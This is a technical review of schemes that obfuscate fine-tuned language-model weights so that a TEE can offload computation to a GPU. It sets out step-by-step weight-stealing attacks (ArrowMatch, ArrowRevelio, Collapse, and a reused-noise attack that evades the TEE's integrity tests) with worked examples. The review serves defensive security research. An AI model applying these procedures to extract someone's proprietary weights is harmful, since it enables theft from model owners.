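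Memory was the other difficulty. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for other apps, but setting up the memory and loading an encrypted 8-billion-weight model on demand adds 11.6 seconds before the first word. A language model always uses its layers in the same order, so TZ-LLM fetches and decrypts later layers while it computes the earlier ones. When memory allows, it also keeps the first layers loaded between requests. The wait for the first word was 76% to 91% shorter than in a simple TEE set-up. After that, the model generated text only 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly than outside the TEE.

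These figures weaken the main argument for obfuscation, that full protection adds too much overhead. But they come from a single development board, and the design requires changes to the operating system and the TEE's software that app developers generally can't make on other companies' phones.

GPUs with a built-in TEE would remove the need for such changes. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can run a model in a protected mode, so a company that installs its model on a customer's H100 servers has little reason to obfuscate the weights. This protection is less common in consumer hardware. In 2024, Li and colleagues noted that an H100 cost about $30,000, while an RTX 4090, a fast consumer card without the protection, cost less than $2,000. In early 2026, Saini and colleagues still listed limited availability as an obstacle to using protected processors.

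Another option for phones may be to extend the TEE to the accelerator. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list several designs that do this, including ASGARD, which uses virtualisation (running software in isolated compartments) on older Arm chips. Samsung Research (2026) reports that compressed AI models ran about 10% slower inside a confidential virtual machine, a protected compartment of this type, with no loss of accuracy.

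Until such hardware is common, many owners will have to leave privately trained weights in ordinary memory. If the model was fine-tuned from a public one, altering a few hundred of those weights is not enough, because a thief can find them by comparing the two models. The owner has to disguise every exposed weight well enough that the thief can no longer match it to its public counterpart.

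## Reordering, rescaling and masking every weight

An owner who fine-tuned a public model can disguise a whole layer by reordering or rescaling the columns of its weight matrix. The released weights are then useless to a thief who only loads or fine-tunes them. But a thief with the public model can match each column to its original. In tests of five such schemes, the stolen copies were nearly as accurate as copies made from unprotected weights. ArrowCloak adds a shared mask to every column to prevent this matching, but in August 2026 researchers removed the mask using only the released weights and the public model.

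### Transformations that the TEE can afford to undo

Each column of a weight matrix produces one output. In the earlier example of a small layer, the input is (2, 1), the columns are (0.5, 0) and (−1, 4), and the outputs are 1 and 2. If the owner swaps the columns, the GPU returns 2 and 1, and the TEE swaps them back. If the owner triples the first column, the GPU returns 3 instead of 1, and the TEE divides by 3.

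These corrections take very little computation. For an *n* × *n* matrix, rescaling the outputs takes *n* operations per input row, while the full multiplication takes *n*². In BERT-base, a small language model with *n* = 768, rescaling takes 768 operations compared with 589,824 for the multiplication.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong et al., 2025) reviewed eight earlier schemes and found that seven keep the TEE's work this small by treating each column separately. The table lists three of the seven and the exception, GroupCover. Y′ is the GPU's output, Π reorders the columns, D multiplies each column by its own secret number, and μ is one secret number for the whole matrix.

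| Scheme | Released matrix | TEE's correction | TEE operations per input row (*n* = 768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransLinkGuard | WΠ | Y′Π⁻¹ | None, only copying |
| SOTER | μW | Y′ / μ | 768 |
| ShadowNet | WDΠ + F | (Y′ − XF)Π⁻¹D⁻¹ | About 1,500 |
| GroupCover | [W₁A₁, …, WₖAₖ]Π | Undo Π, then multiply each group's outputs by its Aᵢ⁻¹ | 589,824 / *k* |

ShadowNet's extra term F is a mask. The GPU computes XF along with the rest of the layer, so the TEE doesn't have to, but this exposes the mask to the attacker. Wang and colleagues count the mask among the additions that an attacker can easily remove.

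GroupCover divides the columns into *k* groups and replaces each column with a secret blend of the columns in its group. To undo the blending, the TEE does a small matrix multiplication for each group. With four groups, this takes 147,456 multiplications per input row, a quarter as many as the whole layer. Using more groups would reduce this number, but each column would then blend with fewer others.

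### ArrowMatch

A column of weights is a vector, so it has a length and a direction. Doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which is twice as long but points the same way. Moving the column to another place in the matrix doesn't change its direction either. If fine-tuning also leaves directions nearly unchanged, a thief can use them to recognise each column.

Wang and colleagues checked this using the cosine of the angle between two columns, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between a private column and the public column it came from averaged 0.9994. It averaged 0.20 with the next most similar public column and about 0.005 with a random one, so mistaken matches should be rare.

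Their attack, ArrowMatch, has three steps:

1. Compare each released column with every column in the same layer of the public model, and assign it to the one with the closest direction. This undoes the reordering.
2. Rescale the released column to the length of its public match. This roughly undoes the scaling.
3. Fine-tune the resulting model on a small set of examples labelled by the victim model, amounting to less than 1% of the training data.

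Suppose the public columns are (3.1, 3.9) and (1.1, −4.1), and the thief finds (6, 8) in the released matrix. Its cosine is 0.9996 with the first public column and −0.62 with the second, so it must have come from the first. The first public column has length 4.98 and the released column has length 10, so the thief multiplies the released column by 0.498 and gets (2.99, 3.99), which is very close to the private column, (3, 4).

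Wang and colleagues attacked SOTER, ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard and two similar schemes, Tempo and TSQP. They used BERT-base, two sizes of the language model GPT-2 and an image model, ViT-base, with seven datasets. The copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker with the unprotected weights. ArrowMatch returned more than 99% of the columns to their correct positions and recovered their lengths to within about 2%.

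These multiples are smaller than those for partly hidden models because the black-box baselines were higher and several of the text tasks have only two possible answers. Individual accuracies show the damage more clearly. For ViT-base on CIFAR-100, the five copies scored between 86.77% and 89.89%, closing 88% to 94% of the gap between the black-box baseline (44.08%) and the white-box baseline (92.76%).

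A thief who fine-tuned the released weights without first matching the columns did far worse, producing copies only 0.64 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, which is close to guessing. For these schemes, the obfuscated weights are a worse starting point than the public model. According to Wang and colleagues, designers commonly used this simple attack as evidence that their schemes worked. The attack's failure shows only that a scheme resists a thief who ignores the public model.

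TSQP was slightly more resistant than the others, at 1.64 times the baseline. In TSQP, the model's owner trains the private model with a penalty for resembling the public one, which pushes the directions of the two models' columns apart. Wang and colleagues found that the penalty has to stay small for the private model to remain accurate, so it can't push them very far.

The ArrowMatch experiments left out GroupCover because of its overhead. GroupCover blends columns, which changes their directions, so ArrowMatch as described would probably fail against it. This prediction comes from the formula, and no experiment confirms it.

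Xiong describes a similar attack in the work that introduced LoRO. The thief matches reordered columns to the public model by similarity, as in ArrowMatch. For a scheme like SOTER, which multiplies every weight in the matrix by the same number μ, the thief needs no matching and can estimate μ by comparing standard deviations. If the released weights have three times the standard deviation of the public ones, μ is about 3.

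### ArrowCloak

To change a column's direction, the owner has to add a vector that points another way. Earlier designers avoided this because they thought the TEE would need a full matrix multiplication to undo it. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the TEE has enough compute to multiply the input by a single column, which takes only *n* multiplications per input row. Their scheme, ArrowCloak, uses this operation.

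The owner builds a mask **v** by adding up the private columns in secret proportions *k*ⱼ. The released version of column *i* is

**w**ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ**w**ᵢ + *q*ᵢ**v**, where **v** = Σ *k*ⱼ**w**ⱼ

The owner chooses secret numbers *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ separately for each column, then reorders the columns. After the GPU does the multiplication, the TEE restores the order, computes X**v** once, subtracts *q*ᵢX**v** from each output and divides the result by *p*ᵢ.

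If three private columns are (3, 4, 1), (1, −4, 2) and (−4, 0, 1), and every proportion is 1, the mask is their sum, (0, 0, 4). With *p* = 2 and *q* = 20, the first column is released as 2 × (3, 4, 1) + 20 × (0, 0, 4) = (6, 8, 82), which points almost entirely along the third axis. If the public versions of the first two columns are (3.1, 3.9, 1.1) and (1.1, −4.1, 2.1), the released column has a cosine of 0.33 with its own public version and 0.37 with the second column's, so ArrowMatch would match it to the wrong column.

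The defence worked well against the attack it was designed for. Copies made with ArrowMatch were on average 1.10 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, and the average stayed at 1.10 when the attacker could use up to half as much data as the owner had trained on. On CIFAR-10 the copy scored 68.53% against a baseline of 51.92%, but in three of the 12 tests the copy did worse than the baseline.

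ArrowCloak was also reasonably fast. On a desktop computer with an Intel TEE, the larger GPT-2 took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak and 23.3 seconds when the whole model ran in the TEE. Slalom, an older system that hides the inputs but leaves the weights readable, took 4.3 seconds. The overhead can be much lower on GPUs that have a TEE mode. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of AI service security, puts it at less than 7% for most language-model queries on Nvidia's Hopper data-centre GPUs.

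### The claim that ArrowCloak rests on a hard problem

Wang and colleagues also argued mathematically that recovering the private weights from ArrowCloak amounts to solving the Learning with Errors (LWE) problem, on which many modern encryption methods depend.

In LWE, someone picks secret whole numbers and publishes equations about them. Each equation contains a small random error and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose the secrets are 5 and 9 and the divisor is 101. One equation might be

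37*s*₁ + 82*s*₂ ≈ 15

because 37 × 5 + 82 × 9 = 923, which leaves a remainder of 14, and the error adds 1. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would give the secrets. With them, and with hundreds of secrets, cryptographers believe that no efficient method exists.

In matrix form, an LWE problem is B = AS + E, where everyone knows A and B, S is the secret, and E holds the errors. Wang and colleagues write the public model's weights in the same form:

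W(public) = W′S + [W(public) − W]

W′ is the released matrix, and S is the matrix that undoes the obfuscation. The thief knows W(public), which corresponds to B, and W′, which corresponds to A. The difference between the public and private weights corresponds to the errors.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) examines the conditions this argument depends on and finds a gap at each step.

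To prove that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as LWE, one must show that a method for breaking ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak to look like an LWE problem, which shows at best that someone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak could still be easy to break, because easy problems are often special cases of hard ones. For example, 3*x* = 12 is easy to solve, even though it is a special case of solving systems of equations, some of which are extremely hard. Liu and colleagues consider this gap enough on its own to invalidate the claim.

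LWE uses whole numbers and a network's weights are fractions, so Wang and colleagues multiply every matrix by the same large factor and round. This breaks the equation because the product then contains the factor twice, while the other terms contain it once. With a factor of 100, for example, 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.17 becomes 50 × 30 + 2 = 17, but the left side is actually 1,502. Taking remainders doesn't correct the mismatch. A valid conversion would need an extra rescaling step and an account of the rounding errors, and the published argument has neither.

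The remainders also matter because LWE without them is easy to solve under mild conditions, according to earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite. The solution uses least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to scattered points. The original equation for the weights has no remainders.

In standard LWE, A is uniformly random and the errors are independent of it. ArrowCloak meets neither condition, because its A and errors both depend on the private weights. The structure of its secret S comes from one reordering, one set of scales and one shared mask, so S isn't a general random matrix either.

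Wang and colleagues tested the errors separately and reported that the differences between public and private weights followed a bell curve in all their models, with a standard deviation above the required 2√*n*, or about 55 for *n* = 768. The size requirement is easy to meet because they measured the standard deviation after multiplying by the conversion factor, so a larger factor gives a larger standard deviation. When Liu and colleagues repeated the checks, every layer met the size requirement. The differences passed the bell-curve check in all 73 layers of BERT-base, 39 of 48 in GPT-2, 1 of 48 in an image classifier, and none of 256 in two image generators.

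Liu and colleagues mention one other public critique, *MOSAIC*, a July 2026 preprint by Chiang and colleagues, who observed that replacing the fine-tuning differences with fresh random noise produces output distinguishable from ArrowCloak's. If the weights behaved like LWE errors, the two outputs should be indistinguishable.

ArrowCloak could still be secure in practice even though its proof is faulty. Testing that requires attacking the scheme.

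### Removing the mask

Liu and colleagues did so with an attack called ArrowRevelio, which exploits the fact that every column's mask points in the same direction. The added term therefore has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single column.

In the example above, the released column is (6, 8, 82) and the mask points along the third axis. Suppose the thief knows this direction. Projection then means deleting the third coordinate from every column, public and released. The released column becomes (6, 8), however much of the mask the owner added. Its public original becomes (3.1, 3.9) and the other public column becomes (1.1, −4.1). This is the same comparison as in the ArrowMatch example, so the thief finds the right match.

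The thief then looks for the scale and the amount of mask that best turn the public column into the released one. The first two coordinates give a scale of about 2.01, and the mask accounts for the remainder in the third. Removing the mask and dividing by the scale gives (2.99, 3.99, 1.1), compared with the private column of (3, 4, 1). The thief recovers the first two private values almost exactly but gets the public value for the third, because the mask hid the change fine-tuning made there.

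The thief doesn't know the mask's direction beforehand but can estimate it from the released matrix. The full attack has four steps:

1. Subtract the average column from all the released columns, and use singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the direction in which they vary most. The columns contain different amounts of a large shared mask, so this is very nearly the direction of the mask.
2. Project that direction out of the released and public columns.
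3. Find the one-to-one matching between them with the highest total cosine.
4. Fit each column's scale and amount of mask, and undo both.

The estimated direction was within 0.032 degrees of the true one in every layer that Liu and colleagues measured. Their analysis predicts that the estimate improves in wider layers, so larger models wouldn't be safer. A weaker mask would be harder for SVD to find, but it would also change the columns' directions less, and at some point ArrowMatch would start to work again.

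ArrowRevelio matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns in six fine-tuned models. The table shows the three classifiers. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original gave the same answer.

| Model and task | Columns matched | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes) | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
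| BERT-base, SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

Agreement was also high, at 98.35%, for a model that outlines growths in medical images. The copies of the two image generators were less exact. The attack matched nearly all their columns, and the copies produced the same main subject as the originals from the same prompt, but details such as accessories and backgrounds differed. Liu and colleagues suggest that small errors in the weights build up over the many steps these models take to produce a picture.

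The thief sends no queries to the victim model and does no fine-tuning. On BERT-base, the attack took 11.5 seconds. Every layer of BERT-base passed the tests that were supposed to show LWE-like errors, but the attack still matched all the model's columns.

But the thief needs the exact public model that the owner started from. When Liu and colleagues instead used a separately trained GPT-2 of the same design, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy scored 51.83% on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

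### Masks with more directions

If one mask direction is too easy to find, the owner can use several. A mask of rank *r* adds a different mixture of *r* secret columns to each released column. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, where the mask could have at most 768 directions. The table's last column shows the arithmetic the TEE needs for the correction, as a share of what it would need to run all the protected multiplications itself.

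| Mask directions (*r*) | Columns matched | Agreement with the original | TEE's share of the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attack correctly identified the number of masked directions every time and still matched nearly all the columns. The copies got worse because the thief recovers only the public value in each masked direction. Masking one direction out of 768 hardly affects the copy, but with 512 masked, the copy may lose two thirds of what fine-tuning changed. It then agrees with the original about half the time, as random guessing would, and the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU.

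The intermediate settings may protect even less than the table shows, because a thief who also sent some queries and fine-tuned the copy, as in ArrowMatch, could probably recover part of the lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues counted operations rather than measuring running time, so the owner's actual overhead could differ too.

Xiong's LoRO uses masks of this type. The owner adds a matrix M = ABᵀ to the weights, where A and B each have *n* rows and only *r* columns. Every entry of M can be non-zero, so the mask can change every weight. To correct the output, the TEE computes XA, multiplies it by Bᵀ and subtracts the product from the output.

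With *r* = 1, A could be the column (1, 2) and B the column (3, 5), so the rows of M are (3, 5) and (6, 10). Adding M to the small layer from earlier gives a released matrix with rows (3.5, 4) and (6, 14). For the input (2, 1), the GPU returns 13 and 22. The TEE computes XA = 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, multiplies it by 3 and 5 to get 12 and 20, and subtracts these from the GPU's results to recover the correct outputs, 1 and 2. In a layer with *n* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, this correction would take about 65,500 multiplications per input row, compared with 16.8 million for the layer.

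LoRO also reduces the memory the TEE needs. Xiong says typical devices have at most 128 MB of secure memory, but storing separate masks for every layer of a 7-billion-weight model could take several gigabytes. LoRO therefore builds the masks for all layers from a few shared factors, which Xiong says reduces the total to tens of megabytes. The owner doesn't have to retrain the model, and the model loses no accuracy.

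In Xiong's tests, stolen copies were 0.94 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier schemes. The attack used matches columns, estimates scales and looks for individual weights that stand out. It has no step for finding and removing a shared set of directions, which is how ArrowRevelio defeats ArrowCloak. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well LoRO resists a thief who knows how it works. Sharing factors between layers could help such a thief further, because several matrices would then contain evidence about the same directions.

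Liu and colleagues did not attack LoRO, but Zhou, Li and colleagues found that it shares a weakness with ArrowCloak, because a low-rank mask changes the columns only in the few directions it spans.

### Reused noise

Even when the weights are hidden, an attacker can sometimes learn the secrets from the numbers that pass between the TEE and the GPU. To protect a language model, TransLinkGuard reorders the rows of one matrix W in each layer. The values *a* that enter this matrix have to be in the same order, so the TEE rearranges them. But the GPU computed those values before the TEE rearranged them, and an attacker who saw both versions could work out the secret order by comparing them.

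The TEE therefore adds random noise *m* before it rearranges the values, as TEESlice does with its one-time pads. It sends the GPU (*a* + *m*)ρ, where ρ is the secret order. The GPU multiplies this by the reordered matrix, ρᵀW, and the two reorderings cancel. The TEE receives *a*W + *m*W and subtracts *m*W. *From Models to Services* describes the same pattern in Slalom, which also checks the GPU's multiplication with a quick randomised test.

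Saini and colleagues measured how much time the TEE saves by reusing noise instead of computing *m*W for every input. With fresh noise for each input, Llama-3-8B took 187 seconds to produce the first word of its answer. This fell to 3.6 seconds when the TEE stored 10 noise vectors and their products with W, then mixed them in new random proportions each time. The stored vectors and products took up about 0.7 MB per layer, compared with 224 MB for W itself.

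They attacked that shortcut. Suppose the TEE stores only one noise vector and multiplies it by a new random number each time. The attacker replaces the values going into the TEE with zeros, so the TEE sends out only reordered noise, such as (4, 2, 2) and then (6, 3, 3). Every output is a multiple of (2, 1, 1).

Next, the attacker puts in (1, 0, 0) and sees (10, 6, 5). Subtracting 5 × (2, 1, 1) leaves (0, 1, 0), so the secret order moves the first value to the second position. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole order.

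With 10 stored vectors, the noise varies in 10 directions instead of one, and the attacker needs slightly more than 10 samples to find them all. Projection then removes the noise, as it removes the mask in ArrowRevelio. The six-minute attack mentioned earlier took 14,346 queries to identify the 14,336 positions in one layer of Llama-3-8B. On a model with 405 billion weights, the attack took about 101 minutes per layer.

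The attacker recovers the exact weights. The copy of Llama-3-8B scored 82.34% on school mathematics problems, the same as the original. Without the TEE, it generated 240 tokens a second instead of 18.

Storing more noise vectors only delays the attack. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of vectors, and a TEE with 128 MB of memory could hold at most about 56 per layer. When the defense used a random selection of the stored vectors each time, the attacker needed more samples but still succeeded.

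Saini and colleagues attacked their own version of TransLinkGuard, which uses stored noise. They argue that TransLinkGuard's designers would need stored noise to make it fast enough for large models. A version with fresh noise would resist the attack but take about 50 times longer to start answering. Saini and colleagues also assume a more active attacker than the other papers do, one who feeds chosen values into the TEE. In the papers by Wang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, the thief can watch everything outside the TEE but not interfere.

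A TEE might notice the interference if it checked the GPU's work. SOTER and TSQP run such checks by adding test inputs whose answers the TEE already knows. But they build these tests from the same 10 stored vectors, so the attacker can compare two batches of traffic, find the directions they share and use them to recognise the tests. The attacker can then answer the tests correctly while tampering with everything else.

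The attacks in this section differ in what the thief must have:

| Attack | Works against | Public model | Queries to the victim | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch | Reordering and rescaling | Needed | Enough to label under 1% of the training data | Yes |
| Xiong's attack | Reordering, rescaling and sparse masks | Needed | A small labelled dataset | Yes |
| ArrowRevelio | ArrowCloak | Needed | None | None |
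| Saini and colleagues' attack | Reordering with reused noise | Not needed | 14,346 for one layer of Llama-3-8B | None |

Limiting queries would make ArrowMatch harder but would not hinder ArrowRevelio. Both attacks fail if the model has no public ancestor. Even then, an attacker who can tamper with the TEE's inputs could recover the weights if the TEE reuses its noise.

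## A single attack on the common obfuscation schemes

Seven published obfuscation schemes, including *NNSplitter*, LoRO and ArrowCloak, are versions of one formula, and a single attack, Collapse, works against that formula. Zhou, Li and colleagues published the formula and the attack in September 2026. When they protected fine-tuned models with *NNSplitter*'s type of sparse mask, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 90.54%, compared with 91.11% for unprotected weights and 62.51% for a thief who had only the public model and a little data (the black-box level). They also propose an extended scheme that kept the accuracy of Collapse's copies at the black-box level on average, but they didn't test it against an attack designed to break it.

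### Four building blocks

In their framework, a usable building block must meet three conditions. The TEE must recover the exact output, it must do far less computation than the layer itself requires, and the released weights must not help a thief build a good copy of the model.

A dense random mask, with an independent random number for every weight, hides every entry but takes too much computation to undo. Undoing it requires as many multiplications as running the layer without the GPU, which is 589,824 per input row for a 768 × 768 layer.

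Earlier designers used four blocks that take much less work to undo:

| Block | Released matrix | Effect on W | TEE operations per input row (*n* = 768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask S | W + S | Changes a few entries | About 12, if 0.002% of entries change |
| Low-rank mask L = ABᵀ | W + L | Changes every entry, but only in *r* directions | 3,072, if *r* = 2 |
| Scaling D | WD | Multiplies each column by its own number | 768 |
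| Permutation Π | WΠ | Reorders the columns | None, only copying |

### One formula for seven schemes

An owner who applies all four blocks releases

W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ

The small layer from earlier sections has rows (0.5, −1) and (0, 4), and it should map the input (2, 1) to the outputs 1 and 2. Suppose S adds 3 to the bottom-left entry, L has rows (3, 5) and (6, 10), D doubles the first column and halves the second, and Π swaps the columns. Adding S and L to the layer gives the rows (3.5, 4) and (9, 14). Scaling by D then gives (7, 2) and (18, 7), and swapping the columns gives the released rows (2, 7) and (7, 18).

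For the input (2, 1), the GPU returns 11 and 32. The TEE swaps them and undoes the scaling to get 16 and 22. The sparse mask added 3 to the first output, and the low-rank mask added 12 to the first and 20 to the second. Subtracting these leaves 1 and 2.

The order in which the owner applies the blocks doesn't matter. Scaling first and then masking, for example, gives WD + L, which equals (W + LD⁻¹)D. The term LD⁻¹ is still a low-rank mask, because rescaling columns doesn't increase rank. Two successive permutations make one permutation, and two sparse masks add up to one that is slightly less sparse. Any combination that the TEE has enough compute to undo therefore reduces to the same formula.

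Zhou, Li and colleagues classify the seven schemes as follows. "Refreshed" means the owner releases new versions of the weights with new secrets from time to time.

| Scheme | Released matrix | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| *NNSplitter* | W + S | Fixed |
| Magnitude | W + S, with about 1% of entries changed | Fixed |
| LoRO | W + L | Refreshed |
| TransLinkGuard | WΠ | Fixed |
| SOTER | WD | Refreshed |
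| TSQP | WD | Fixed |
| ArrowCloak | (W + L)DΠ | Refreshed |

An attack that breaks the full formula should also break the simpler schemes it contains. A thief who holds a file protected only by a permutation could add the masks and scaling and then run the same attack. The formal proof makes the strong assumption that the thief can imitate the full scheme's output perfectly, but the experiments also include five of the simpler schemes.

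GroupCover doesn't fit the formula because it blends columns together. Zhou, Li and colleagues did not attack it but point out that it chooses which columns to blend by the distance between them. Fine-tuning moves columns only slightly, so the public model may help a thief guess the groups.

### How Collapse works

None of the four blocks fully hides a column's direction. Permutation and scaling don't change it, a sparse mask barely tilts it, and a low-rank mask changes it only within a subspace of a few dimensions out of hundreds. Collapse exploits all three weaknesses. The thief needs several versions of the released weights, the public ancestor, and a set of examples labelled by the victim model that is at most 1% the size of its training data. In the main experiments, the sparse mask S stays fixed while the owner refreshes the low-rank mask L, the scaling D and the permutation Π.

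Each version has its columns in a different order, so the thief first works out which columns correspond. The thief tests for this using rank, the number of independent directions in a set of columns. For example, the columns (3, 4, 1) and (6, 8, 2) together have rank 1 because they point the same way.

Suppose each version has a mask with two directions, and the thief takes 32 columns from each of two versions. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the 64 released columns contain only 36 independent directions: 32 from the originals and two from each mask. Each original in the second set that isn't in the first adds one more, so a rank of 38 means the sets share 30 originals. The test works as long as they share more than four.

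The thief starts with two random sets of columns and swaps columns one at a time, keeping each swap that increases the overlap, until the sets match completely. To pair up the columns, the thief removes one from each set and checks whether the rest still match, which means the two removed columns came from the same original. The thief then adds the layer's remaining columns in the same way. In BERT-base, two random sets of 80 columns overlap enough to start this process about 94% of the time.

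**Removing the low-rank mask.** Different versions hide different directions, so the thief can fill the gaps in one from another. For example, if the private column is (3, 4, 1), one version might hide the third coordinate and appear as (3, 4, 82). Another might double the column and hide the first coordinate, appearing as (57, 8, 2). A thief who knows which coordinates are masked can compare the second coordinates, 4 and 8, and see that the second version has twice the scale of the first. The missing third coordinate is therefore 2 / 2 = 1, which completes the column.

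Real masks don't line up with single coordinates, so the thief has to find their directions. Collapse does this with two pairs of versions. Within each pair, the thief picks two separate groups of columns that come from different originals, so the only directions the groups share are those of the masks. The thief then solves a system of equations for each column. With two mask directions per version, each system has nine unknowns and, in BERT-base, 768 equations.

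ArrowRevelio works from one version, so it can recover only the public value in a masked direction, whereas Collapse recovers the private value from another version.

**Comparing with the public model.** The thief now has (W + S)D, with the columns in an unknown order, and finishes the job in five steps:

1. Match each column to the public column with the closest direction, as in ArrowMatch.
2. Estimate how much the owner scaled it.
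3. Measure how far each entry lies from its public counterpart, divide by the typical deviation in that row and column, and flag the largest results in each layer.
4. Replace the flagged entries with their public values, and rescale each column to its public length.
5. Fine-tune the model on the labelled examples.

Attacking *NNSplitter* requires only the comparison and the fine-tuning. The scheme uses no low-rank mask and leaves the columns in their original order, so a single copy of the file is enough.

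### Why *NNSplitter*'s changes stand out

*NNSplitter* keeps its altered weights within the normal range, but a thief who can measure how far each weight has moved from its public value can still find them. Wang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.9994 between private and public columns. For columns of equal length, that corresponds to a difference of about 3.5% of the length, so fine-tuning typically moved a weight by about 3.5% of a typical weight's size.

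If the owner raises a weight from near zero to one standard deviation, no clipping limit or search for outliers would find it, because in a layer whose weights follow a bell curve, about a third are at least that far from zero. But the weight has moved about 29 times as far as fine-tuning typically moves one. In BERT-base, where the differences from fine-tuning follow a bell curve, the largest natural change in a layer of 589,824 weights would be about five times the typical one. To stay hidden, the owner would have to keep each alteration below about 17% of the weights' standard deviation, and changes that small would probably do little damage unless there were a great many.

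Making the altered weights look statistically normal therefore addresses a different threat. Song, Xiong and Sun (2026) found in *DistShield* that schemes which obfuscate only the critical weights leave abnormal clusters in the weight distribution. An attack based on these clusters recovered over 97% of the model's performance. Their scheme preserves the distribution, which should help against a thief who doesn't have the public ancestor. It wouldn't by itself prevent the comparison in *Collapse*, which is made weight by weight.

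In a test on BERT-base with all four blocks in place, Zhou, Li and colleagues measured how well Collapse found the sparse mask. Of the entries it flagged, 99.36% were altered, and it flagged 99.22% of all the altered entries. Because these two figures are nearly equal, Collapse must have flagged almost exactly as many entries as were altered. The attacker therefore seems to have known how many entries to look for, which is a fair assumption if the scheme's settings are public. A thief who didn't know could flag too many, but this would do limited harm because the public values are close to the private ones.

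The other steps were just as accurate. Over three runs, Collapse aligned 100% of the columns between versions and matched 100% of them to the public model, and its estimate of the low-rank mask was 99.97% similar to the real one.

### Results

The main experiment used four models and four tasks. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers. QNLI asks whether a passage answers a question, and SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive. These are the results for *NNSplitter*'s type of mask:

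| Model | Task | Black-box baseline | Obfuscated model | After Collapse | White-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | CIFAR-100 | 68.44% | 1.94% | 90.28% | 90.44% |
| BERT-base | MNLI | 45.80% | 33.01% | 84.67% | 84.67% |
| BERT-base | QNLI | 63.48% | 49.80% | 90.43% | 90.43% |
| BERT-base | SST-2 | 58.20% | 49.02% | 93.16% | 93.16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MNLI | 66.41% | 34.77% | 83.79% | 84.38% |
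| Qwen2.5-0.5B | QNLI | 62.11% | 50.00% | 89.84% | 91.99% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SST-2 | 51.17% | 49.02% | 94.34% | 94.14% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MNLI | 72.36% | 34.18% | 89.26% | 91.41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | QNLI | 67.58% | 47.07% | 93.16% | 93.75% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SST-2 | 69.53% | 47.27% | 96.48% | 96.68% |
| **Average** | | **62.51%** | **39.61%** | **90.54%** | **91.11%** |

On average, Collapse closed 98% of the gap between the black-box and white-box baselines. It did about as well against the other schemes, averaging 90.63% for LoRO, 90.59% for TransLinkGuard, 90.53% for TSQP, 90.33% for ArrowCloak and 89.97% for the full formula. In all 60 tests, the copy came within three points of the white-box baseline.

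The result for LoRO weakens an earlier claim the most. In tests by LoRO's designer, copies of LoRO models reached only 0.94 times the black-box baseline, but copies made with Collapse, which removes the shared mask directions, reached 1.45 times the baseline.

The paper's text and table caption disagree on whether the 39.61% includes fine-tuning. Some results suggest that the models had learned nothing. BERT-base, for example, scored exactly 53.52% on SST-2 under four schemes, as it would if it gave the same answer to every question. But the averages for the six schemes are 0.63 to 0.66 times the black-box baseline, close to the 0.64 that Wang and colleagues reported for copies they did fine-tune from obfuscated weights.

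This matters particularly for *NNSplitter* because, if 39.61% is the accuracy before training, we can't tell how much of the recovery came from finding the altered weights and how much from fine-tuning. The scores for finding the weights suggest that this accounted for most of the recovery, but testing that directly would require fine-tuning a copy without replacing any weights.

Zhou, Li and colleagues ran each accuracy test with a single random seed. Nearly all the language scores in the table are multiples of 1/1,024, which suggests that they used at most about a thousand questions per test. At 90% accuracy, a thousand questions give a random error of about one point, so the small differences between schemes could be noise. The 28-point gap between Collapse and the black-box baseline is far too large to be noise, though a better-trained baseline might narrow it. With about 670 labelled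 film reviews, Qwen2.5-0.5B learned almost nothing, while the larger Qwen model reached 69.53%.

They also reproduced only *NNSplitter*'s change to the weight matrix, W + S, and applied it to transformers. The original work used convolutional image classifiers and a trained controller that chose which weights to change. The controller doesn't keep those weights close to their public values, so the original scheme should be just as vulnerable if the victim model has a public ancestor.

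Without a public ancestor, the result depends on the scheme. The thief can't flag *NNSplitter*'s changes this way and has to fall back on clipping, sorting or plain fine-tuning. LoRO would offer less protection, because the thief can align versions and remove the low-rank mask without the public model, and LoRO adds nothing else to W. If each refresh uses new mask directions, the thief can recover the private weights even when the owner trained the model from scratch. With ArrowCloak, the column order and scales would stay hidden. The experiments don't cover either case, since all the victims had public ancestors.

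### Why changing the keys can help the thief

Zhou, Li and colleagues argue that changing keys frequently can increase the damage from a leak in these schemes, because each refresh gives the thief another partly disguised copy of the same weights. In most security systems, frequent key changes limit the damage from any one leak.

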